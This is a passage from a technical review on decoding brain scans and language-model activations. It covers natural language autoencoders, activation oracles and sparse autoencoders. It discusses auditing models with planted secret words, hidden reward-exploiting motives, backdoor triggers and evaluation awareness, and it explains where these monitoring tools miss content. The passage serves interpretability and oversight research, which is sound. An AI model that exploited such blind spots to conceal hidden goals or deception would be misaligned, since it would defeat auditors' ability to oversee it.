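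The researchers also tested decoding after removing whole clusters from the training data. To decode images of skiing, for example, they trained on everything except the skiing cluster and compared the results with training on an equally large set that included all the clusters. Without the relevant cluster, the decoded features often failed to match the right cluster at all and tended to match clusters in the training set instead. Two-way identification still often stayed above chance, so the researchers would have missed this failure if they had used only that measure.

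They also tested StableDiffusionReconstruction on meaningless brain data, made by shuffling each voxel's readings across the test images. The original study had generated five images per scan and shown the one most similar to the true image. When they selected images the same way, the shuffled data also produced convincing examples. Brain-Diffuser's published results did not involve this selection, so the finding doesn't apply to them directly.

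Even with perfect decoding, the text-guided methods would not have reconstructed images faithfully. When the researchers gave the generators an image's true features, these methods produced pictures with a similar meaning but different visual details. The researchers conclude that these methods mostly classify the scan into a known category and then generate a realistic picture of that category.

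### How far the criticism extends

The failure on Deeprecon has more than one possible cause. Deeprecon contains about 8,000 brain samples per subject, compared with 30,000 in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and the criticism relies on one subject from each. Kamitani's group developed iCNN and collected Deeprecon, so the comparison wasn't fully independent. The test with removed clusters is better evidence that the methods depend on familiar categories, because both training sets were the same size and came from the same dataset.

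In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto changed how they chose which images to show, picking three of the five generated images at random. *Dynadiff* (2025), which describes a newer decoder, reports lower accuracy for content that is uncommon in the training data. For example, the decoder poorly reconstructed a picture of scissors and pens.

The 45.7% retrieval result suggests that a decoder can do more than classify images into 40 categories. It doesn't address the criticism about new categories, because the training and test images again came from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues also accept that images generated from decoded meaning can usefully illustrate that meaning, as long as nobody treats them as copies of what the person saw.

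### Why predictions collapse onto the training set

The methods' dependence on familiar categories follows partly from the mathematics of ridge regression. For a new scan, the predicted feature vector is always a weighted sum of the training vectors:

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the feature vector of training image *i*, and the scan affects only the weights mᵢ. Suppose the training vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true vector for a new image is (0.6, 0, 0.8). No weighted sum of the training vectors can have anything but 0 in the last position, so the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. Better brain recordings could not reduce this error.

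Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It acts like a prior that rules out every feature vector outside the range of the training set, much as the 2009 decoder's library ruled out every image it didn't contain. Brain-Diffuser, for example, is trained on 8,859 images to predict 91,168 numbers for an image's layout, so its predictions can vary along less than a tenth of the possible dimensions.

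Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, show that a shortage of training images can cause this problem even when the images don't form clusters. They separate the error of a prediction into two parts:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + ‖y* − y‖²

Here y is the true feature vector and y* is the closest vector to y that a weighted sum of the training vectors can produce. In the example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.2, 0) has a total squared error of 0.69, of which 0.05 comes from choosing the wrong weights and 0.64 from the limits of the training set.

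The second, unavoidable part of the error can be computed without brain data, so researchers can check a planned experiment before scanning anyone. Otsuka and colleagues did this for Deeprecon with 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 training images. This part of the error grew as the training set shrank, and even with all 1,200 images it accounted for most of the error in predictions from real scans.

One possible remedy is to select a different small set of voxels for each feature, so that predictions are no longer confined to weighted sums of the training vectors. Another is to use more varied training images. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, a decoder trained on a few clusters never identified a new one, but a decoder trained on enough clusters, with the same total amount of data, identified new clusters as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion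 to the number of feature dimensions, so the training images don't need to cover every combination of features.

### Baselines without brain data

Researchers can measure how much of a decoder's score comes from its prior by training and testing it on random numbers instead of activations. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined this baseline with an upper limit, obtained by giving the image generator the true features. If the random baseline scores 0.20 and the upper limit is 0.35, a decoder that scores 0.30 covers two thirds of the range between them.

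The researchers also trained decoders that had to compress each scan into a short list of numbers. Brain-Diffuser normally uses about 14,000 voxels. When limited to 50 numbers, it kept 100% of its SSIM, 95% of its CLIP similarity, 89% of its pixel correlation and 75% of its score on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity. Those 50 numbers varied mainly along about 16 dimensions.

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the decoder needs surprisingly little information from the brain. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the compressed decoder performs, because the random baseline was already high and part of each score would remain without any brain data. Fifty decimal numbers can also carry a lot of information. The result shows that Brain-Diffuser relies on few dimensions of the scan, but other decoders might use more.

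The language decoder of Tang and colleagues also had a high baseline. When given random numbers instead of scans, it produced text with a BERTScore of about 0.79. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.80 would therefore be poor evidence of decoding.

Random numbers and shuffled voxels don't resemble real activity patterns, so a decoder may fail on them merely because they are unusual. Using real activations from a different input avoids this problem. When Yamamoto and colleagues gave these to their image-generator oracle, it still correctly answered more than a third of the questions about added details.

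### New examples and new categories

A decoder, like an encoding model, may succeed by memorising its training pictures if it is tested only on new measurements of responses to those pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder trained and tested on the same photographs of cats and dogs could succeed even with activity from the retina. Researchers should therefore test decoders on photographs of different cats and dogs.

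Even then, the decoder might rely on the shape of the ears or the eyes. Researchers can test this with artificial pictures that contain only some of the differences between cats and dogs. If the decoder still works on pictures that differ only in the shape of the ears, this supports the idea that the brain area encodes ear shape.

For a decoder that produces open-ended images or text, the test set should also include whole categories that were missing from training. If the training data included no skiing, an output that shows a snowy slope is much better evidence of general decoding than an accurate picture from a familiar category. A decoder that fails on the new category can still be useful, but researchers can claim less for it.

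### A reader with only the input text

When a decoder describes a language model's activations, its answer may come from the input text rather than anything particular to the model. Activations can contain enough information to reconstruct the whole prompt, so the decoder might recover part of the text and infer its answer from that. To test for this, researchers can give another language model the text without the activations and ask it the same questions.

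Suppose a verbalizer identifies the topic of a passage 80% of the time, and the text-only reader does so 85% of the time. The verbalizer's score then provides no evidence of privileged information, meaning information about the target model that the text doesn't contain. But if the verbalizer correctly predicts the model's next mistake 60% of the time and the reader does so 20% of the time, the activations probably provided information that the reader couldn't work out from the text.

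The existing comparisons are suggestive but limited. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle beat a text-only reader at explaining changes in a model's reasoning, but the difference was about three cases out of 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B also estimated facts such as an author's age better from NLA descriptions than from the text, but the verbalizer had already written about the passage, and this extra work may explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would let the text-only reader write its own notes first and give it equivalent training.

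Another approach is to keep the text the same and change the model. If only one of two models has a secret word, a description based on the model's internal state should mention the word only for that model. In tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the further-trained Qwen NLA rarely named another model's secret word, which is evidence that its descriptions depended on the model as well as the text.

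### Training on deliberately false descriptions

An NLA's reconstruction score can be high even when nearly all its claims are false. Researchers showed this in a 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, they trained one NLA on Claude's normal descriptions of texts and another on descriptions in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. For example, Claude wrote that an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art claimed the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

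The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true, such as the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoid the word "true" because it might suggest that the claim also describes the model's computation correctly, which they couldn't check. An "implausible" claim is false about the text or the world, but it could still describe the computation correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims made about 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit to some.

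| Warm start | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After joint training, the two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, but 99.3% of the claims made by the NLA trained on false descriptions were still implausible. Plausible claims were about eleven times as common in the normal NLA. Joint training improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate.

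The researchers suggest two explanations. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else false, and reconstruction depends heavily on descriptions of that word. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary consistently with the text, in which case the reconstructor can learn what they indicate.

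Joint training removed content irrelevant to the activation. In one version, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changed used some of them without helping reconstruction. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. Training can still leave false statements in place if they help reconstruction.

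The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's standard setup. Even the normal NLA made very few plausible claims. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. However, the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either Qwen NLA, which is further evidence that reconstruction scores can't be used to compare how accurate descriptions are.

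### Identification without explanation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem follows from the NLA's training objective. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. For example, the first half of a description might link an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half might describe it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

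Šekrst and Geld point out that when a characterising claim affects the reconstruction, it is credited for moving the reconstructed vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true. They cite as support deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which removing false claims related to the text increased the error more than removing unrelated false claims did. This result is expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic. But the tests covered only claims about the text, so they provide no direct evidence about claims that explain the model's reasoning.

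Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because they don't treat reconstruction as proof. They recommend using descriptions as hypotheses, and they confirmed their own case studies with other evidence, such as training data for the Russian answers and attribution graphs for the rigged code tool. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but object that such checks are often unavailable where auditors most need them. For a hidden goal or strategic deception in a deployed model, auditors may have no known answer to compare with the description.

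They also consider the checks on evaluation awareness incomplete. The steering and prompt-editing results support the claim that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could represent the belief "I am being tested", artificial wording, or the format of a benchmark, and the same manipulations might affect all three.

The argument is convincing about what a reconstruction score can prove, but it doesn't imply that characterising claims are usually false. Such claims can still lead to useful experiments. Šekrst and Geld propose marking characterising claims as hypotheses until they pass an independent test and reporting them separately from identifying claims. They also recommend reporting how often an NLA's checkable claims are false and using this rate as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check, although they acknowledge that the two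 rates may differ.

### Planted content

Researchers can test a decoder against a known answer by training a model to have a secret word, a hidden goal or an unusual habit, then checking whether the decoder finds it. The result is stronger if the answer is hard to guess, as when Karvonen and colleagues shuffled facts among invented people, and if the decoder doesn't report the same content for a model without it.

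Planted content may be easier to find than content that arises in ordinary training. Narrow training on one secret can leave a strong and consistent trace in the activations, whereas a goal learned gradually might appear only in certain situations. A decoder could therefore find every secret word in a test and still miss a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training. Conversely, a decoder may fail a test because the planted information was absent from the layer or token under study.

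### Changing the network

A causal test changes a representation and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as the description of that representation implies. Šekrst and Geld use an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represented Texas and then used it to produce "Austin". If so, replacing the representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when the researchers tried it.

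Damaging any important part of the network might prevent it from answering "Austin", but it is unlikely to answer "Sacramento" unless the changed activations help determine which state's capital it names. Suppose the replacement would produce "Sacramento" 50% of the time if the explanation were right, while random changes of the same size produce it 1% of the time. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If random changes produced it 25% of the time, the ratio would be only 2.

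Removing a representation and replacing it test different claims. If removing a representation of Texas changes the answer, the network needed that representation under the conditions of the test. If replacing it with a representation of California produces "Sacramento", the new representation is enough to redirect the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or the intervention may have been too weak.

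A successful intervention can still leave open what the edited state represents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld note that the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. To distinguish among these, researchers would need a test where the three interpretations predict different behaviour. For example, they could ask the model to explain the scoring rule without choosing a number. The edit should change the explanation if it altered a representation of the rule, but not if it only made odd numbers more likely.

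Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor to make such tests easier to run. A researcher changes one characterising claim in the description, reconstructs an activation from each version, and measures the difference. If the two reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score provides no support for the claim. If they differ, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model, as in the rabbit-to-mouse edit, and check whether its behaviour changes as the edited claim predicts. Steering with random changes of the same size would show how often the predicted behaviour occurs by chance.

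## Where distributed activations resist decoding

A failed test doesn't show why the decoder failed. The activation may lack the content, or hold it in a form the decoder can't use. Most of the content may be at other tokens or layers, the decoder may have learned not to output it, or there may be no word that fits it. These causes need different remedies, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

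### Content the activation has lost

If two inputs produce the same activation, they have the same likelihood, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. When three equally common inputs share an activation, no decoder can pick the right one more than a third of the time.

fMRI loses content in this way because each voxel pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. Suppose half of a voxel's neurons respond with 10 to vertical stripes and 2 to horizontal ones, and the other half do the reverse. The average response is 6 in both cases, so the reading contains no trace of a difference that every neuron registers. If 70% of the pictures have vertical stripes, a decoder with an accurate prior answers "vertical" every time. It is right 70% of the time without using the scan at all. A better image prior would make the reconstructed stripes look more natural, but it would not make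 them more likely to match what the person saw.

A voxel rarely contains equal numbers of both kinds of neuron. If 52% of its neurons prefer vertical stripes, its average responses to the two patterns are 6.16 and 5.84. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and both patterns equally common, one such voxel identifies the stripes correctly 56% of the time, and a hundred with independent noise do so about 95% of the time. The 2008 photograph decoder did much worse when Kay and colleagues removed orientation and spatial frequency from its encoding models, so some information about orientation does survive pooling in practice. If no difference remains after pooling, adding voxels or repeating the scan doesn't help, and researchers need a finer measurement.

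Researchers can test for this loss directly in an artificial network by running two inputs and comparing the activations. Model metamers show that late layers of image networks respond almost identically to photographs and to patterns that people can't recognise. Language models, at least in theory, produce different activations for different prompts, but an auditor may want to know something that the prompt doesn't determine, such as what the model would have done with a different prompt.

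*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a test of this kind. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then a final question in which the square marked a wrong one. Some of its wrong answers became correct when the researchers removed the square, and others did not. A language model tried to tell these two kinds of error apart using a natural language autoencoder's description of the activation at the last square. The score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes that helped on most other tests did not raise it.

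The paper suggests that the activations may contain little information about how the model would respond to a different prompt. It cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader with only the transcript. This evidence is tentative because a better decoder might succeed. The argument about voxels doesn't have this weakness, since two identical readings can't support different conclusions.

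### Features that are not single directions

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that each feature has its own direction. A network might instead store the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same value, 0.62, along the Monday direction, so a decoder that reads only this direction can't distinguish them, though a linear decoder that reads two directions can. A sparse autoencoder might represent the circle with seven entries, one for each day, but the list of entries would not show that Sunday is next to Monday.

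Activations can contain information that no linear probe can decode. Let *x* be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let *y* be the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree if *x* and *y* are equal. A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y, which gives w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂ for the two agreeing cases, and w₁ − w₂ and −w₁ + w₂ for the two disagreeing cases. Each pair adds up to zero, so no threshold can have both agreeing cases above it and both disagreeing cases below it. A decoder that multiplies *x* by *y* can separate them, but it may be computing the agreement itself, just as a classifier can find faces in retinal activity even though the retina doesn't recognize faces.

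These examples prove that the decoders would fail on such codes, but not that such codes are common in real networks. A failed linear probe doesn't establish that an activation uses such a code, because the activation may lack the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to read nonlinear codes, but one can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

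### Split features, absorbed features and the unexplained remainder

Even when every concept has its own direction, a sparse autoencoder can divide concepts differently than people do. In feature splitting, a large dictionary has entries for "husky" and "poodle" but no single entry for "dog". In feature absorption, a "dog" entry exists but does not activate for some dogs because a more specific entry activates instead.

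The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose every dog adds (1, 0) to the activation and every husky also adds (0, 1), so a husky produces (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for these two parts needs both at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the same activation at strength 1.41, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. It also lowers the L0 penalty, because one feature is active instead of two. The "dog" entry then activates for other dogs but not for huskies. If huskies make up 10% of the dogs, a detector based on this entry misses 10% of the dogs, and readers can't tell this from its label.

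This calculation shows why training can reward absorption whenever one concept always implies another, but not how often this happens. One remedy is to combine several entries, but the SAE classifiers Kantamneni and colleagues built this way still usually did worse than probes on the whole activation.

Sparse autoencoders also fail to reproduce part of the activation. In tests by Lubana and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE left 21% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations on web text unexplained. The Claude NLAs, with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, leave 20% to 40% unexplained.

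A dictionary could explain nearly all the variance in activations and still lack a rare concept that matters a great deal to an auditor. A feature that activates at strength 1 on one token in 1,000 contributes a variance of only about 0.001. If the total variance is 10, leaving out this feature raises the unexplained share by 0.01 percentage points. The unexplained share of variance therefore does not measure the share of concepts that are missing.

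Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which agents audited the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden motive. The agents could find the motive with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training text left out the documents about flaws in reward models. Adding relevant text to the SAE's training data can therefore help, but the auditor must already have that text.

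### Content spread over tokens and layers

A decoder that reads one activation can miss content that is easy to find elsewhere in the network. In their own audit of this model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one NLA on a layer just before the middle and another two thirds of the way through. They applied the earlier-layer NLA to nine prompts, including ordinary ones such as a request for an omelette recipe. Its descriptions mentioned exploiting reward models and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study.

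The later-layer NLA did not mention reward models, although it often described individual habits the model had learned. Lindsey and colleagues had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers. Because two different methods agree, a fault in one NLA is a less likely explanation for the missing concept. The general concept of reward-model bias may help select a habit in the middle of the network, after which only the habit remains easy to read. However, both results come from the same deliberately altered model.

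The choice of token matters too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the NLA descriptions at only 14% to 27% of token positions. The same text produced different answers for models with different secrets, so the NLAs were not just reconstructing the text. If positions were independent, ten random tokens would reveal the word at least once in 78% to 96% of cases. The real chance may be lower because informative tokens tend to cluster.

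NLA descriptions can miss a concept even at tokens close to where the model states it. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA descriptions at tokens next to those remarks did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not yet have an explanation.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar gap between layers in eight language models. The researchers corrupted a token that named the subject of a question, then restored only the signs (plus or minus) of its original activation at one early layer. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. But they could read the answer from the signs only in late layers, with 68% to 80% accuracy. The paper concludes that the answer's content is already present in the earliest layers. However, restoring the signs may only restore the subject,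 from which later layers can compute the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a better decoder could find the answer in early layers.

### Changing a belief across many tokens

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) tests how widely a belief is spread within a language model by trying to change that belief. In the task, the model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, it sees which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The model, a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

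To implant a new belief, such as a strong preference for long flights, they averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the ideal assistant held that belief most strongly. They then mixed this average *v* into the model's activations:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αv

where α sets the strength of the edit. The table shows how often the model switched to the right flight in cases where the new belief should have changed its recommendation. In these tests, α was 1, so the average replaced the original activation completely.

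| Layers edited | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 46% | 68% |
| 4 | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| 8 | 28% | 78% | 96% |

The largest edit also changed about 24% of the recommendations that should have stayed the same, so the researchers used half strength for their main test. At that strength, accuracy averaged 77% across cases that should change and cases that should not, compared with 50% for a model that never changes its answer. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the edit's content, not just its size.

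This is good evidence that the model's use of the belief doesn't depend on any single token or layer, but weaker evidence that the belief is hard to decode. If 32 tokens each held a complete copy, changing four of them would leave 28 with the old belief, yet a decoder could read the belief from any one token. Probes on single tokens worked fairly well. Their average divergence from the ideal belief (0 is a perfect match) fell to 0.25, while a uniform guess had a divergence of at least 0.62 for every flight feature. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that spreading the belief out still adds some error to the decoded beliefs, but they haven't shown this directly.

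### Reading more layers and tokens

The obvious remedy is to give the decoder more activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an NLA that receives one token's activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B but reconstructs only layer 24. The original NLA had revealed six secret words more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, although it was trained only on layer 24. The new version did better than the original on these words and on concepts that the researchers added to the activations at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests.

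The researchers also added an average of the activations at all earlier tokens, weighted according to the current token. This helped the NLA identify the period in which a book was written but made little difference elsewhere. In another version, the NLA received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens separately. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original NLA. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. Giving the NLA more activations can therefore make it easier for it to score well by quoting the input, although the researchers did not find that this hurt its results on their other tests.

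Some networks don't spread the relevant content over layers. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found that the final layer of sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector, was far better than earlier layers for retrieving matching concepts. Combining layers didn't help because the earlier ones contained little that the final layer lacked. It is therefore worth comparing single layers before building a decoder that uses many of them.

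### Content the decoder fails to report

A trained decoder can have the right information and still give the wrong answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* demonstrates this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each conceal one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". The researchers trained some activation oracles on the original model's activations and others on the activations of a model with a secret word. The second group got worse at reading the secret word from its training, although the researchers had expected it to improve.

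| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The "moon" oracle did the reverse. Each oracle therefore had trouble with the one word it was trained on, but had not lost its general ability to decode secrets.

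The missing word was still inside the oracle. A linear probe on one of its late layers identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, while the oracle's output layer often ranked it low. Removing the oracle's additional trained weights from layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. A plausible explanation is that a trace of the secret word is present in all the training activations but is irrelevant to the training answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

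This is strong evidence that blind spots can occur, since the researchers found the missing information and partly restored the answers. But they tested only one base model and five planted words. Blind spots are not inevitable. The NLA in the Haiku 3.5 audit started from the misaligned model and still revealed the hidden motive. An auditor can reduce the risk by also using an oracle trained on the original model, which requires no extra training if one already exists.

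How easily a concept can be read from activations can also depend on what the network is doing. In one example, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gave a model the same passage with four different tasks and ranked vocabulary words by how well they matched its activations. In layers 42 to 45, the concept of interest ranked at or near the top in the two tasks that required the model to put it into words. The list contained words such as "sentence" when the model only had to check for a question mark, and blanks when it only had to continue the passage. This is a single example, but it suggests trying several tasks before concluding that a model lacks a concept.

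Some information may be impossible for a language model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A model might be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They call the concern speculative and say that it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. This is only slightly reassuring, because an audit that misses something the model can't verbalize can look the same as one with nothing to find. A better test would be to plant a trigger, confirm with a probe that the activations contain it, and check whether an NLA can describe it.

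If a natural language autoencoder (NLA) fails to report some content after limited training, that is weaker evidence that the content can't be put into words than the same failure after longer training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores for finding secret words and artificially added concepts kept rising for most of the training run, so the NLA could learn to describe some content that it had missed earlier.

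### Concepts without a name

There may be no familiar word for how a network groups inputs. Suppose a feature activates for huskies and wolves in snow, but not for either animal indoors or for snow without an animal. "Wolf", "dog" and "snow" each fit only some of the examples. A longer phrase fits better, but a describer who prefers short, common labels may never propose it.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested whether labels can be used to find the features they describe. The researchers took pairs of sparse-autoencoder features and wrote a rule for the tokens that activated both. They then searched for the features that best matched all the tokens the rule accepted. For 24 of 37 pairs, the search returned a third, much broader feature. A language model judged 23 of these cases and found the broader feature unrelated in meaning in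 12 of them. For example, the rule for one pair described farming terms, but the search returned a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

The result shows that a reasonable-sounding label can miss the distinction the network makes. The distinction may still have a name, because a better rule might have led back to the right pair. The evidence for unnameable concepts is therefore weaker than the evidence for bad labels.

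*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* emphasises that a sparse autoencoder gets its labels only after training. An NLA has a built-in describer, but the describer's vocabulary also comes from outside the network. The prompt for the warm-start summaries suggested categories such as grammar, genre, tone and narrative momentum, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

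Reconstruction does little to correct a slightly wrong description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment that used an NLA's reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor selected the NLA's own description of an activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than chance. The NLA's own descriptions may also have contained false claims, which would make the test harder to interpret.

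The paper proposes training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones. That could help with claims that researchers can check against the text, but for a concept without a name, nobody knows which description to reward. Researchers can still use the concept by recording its direction and testing whether its strength predicts a behaviour or changing that strength alters the output. If a label is necessary, it helps to publish it with examples that activate the feature and similar examples that don't.
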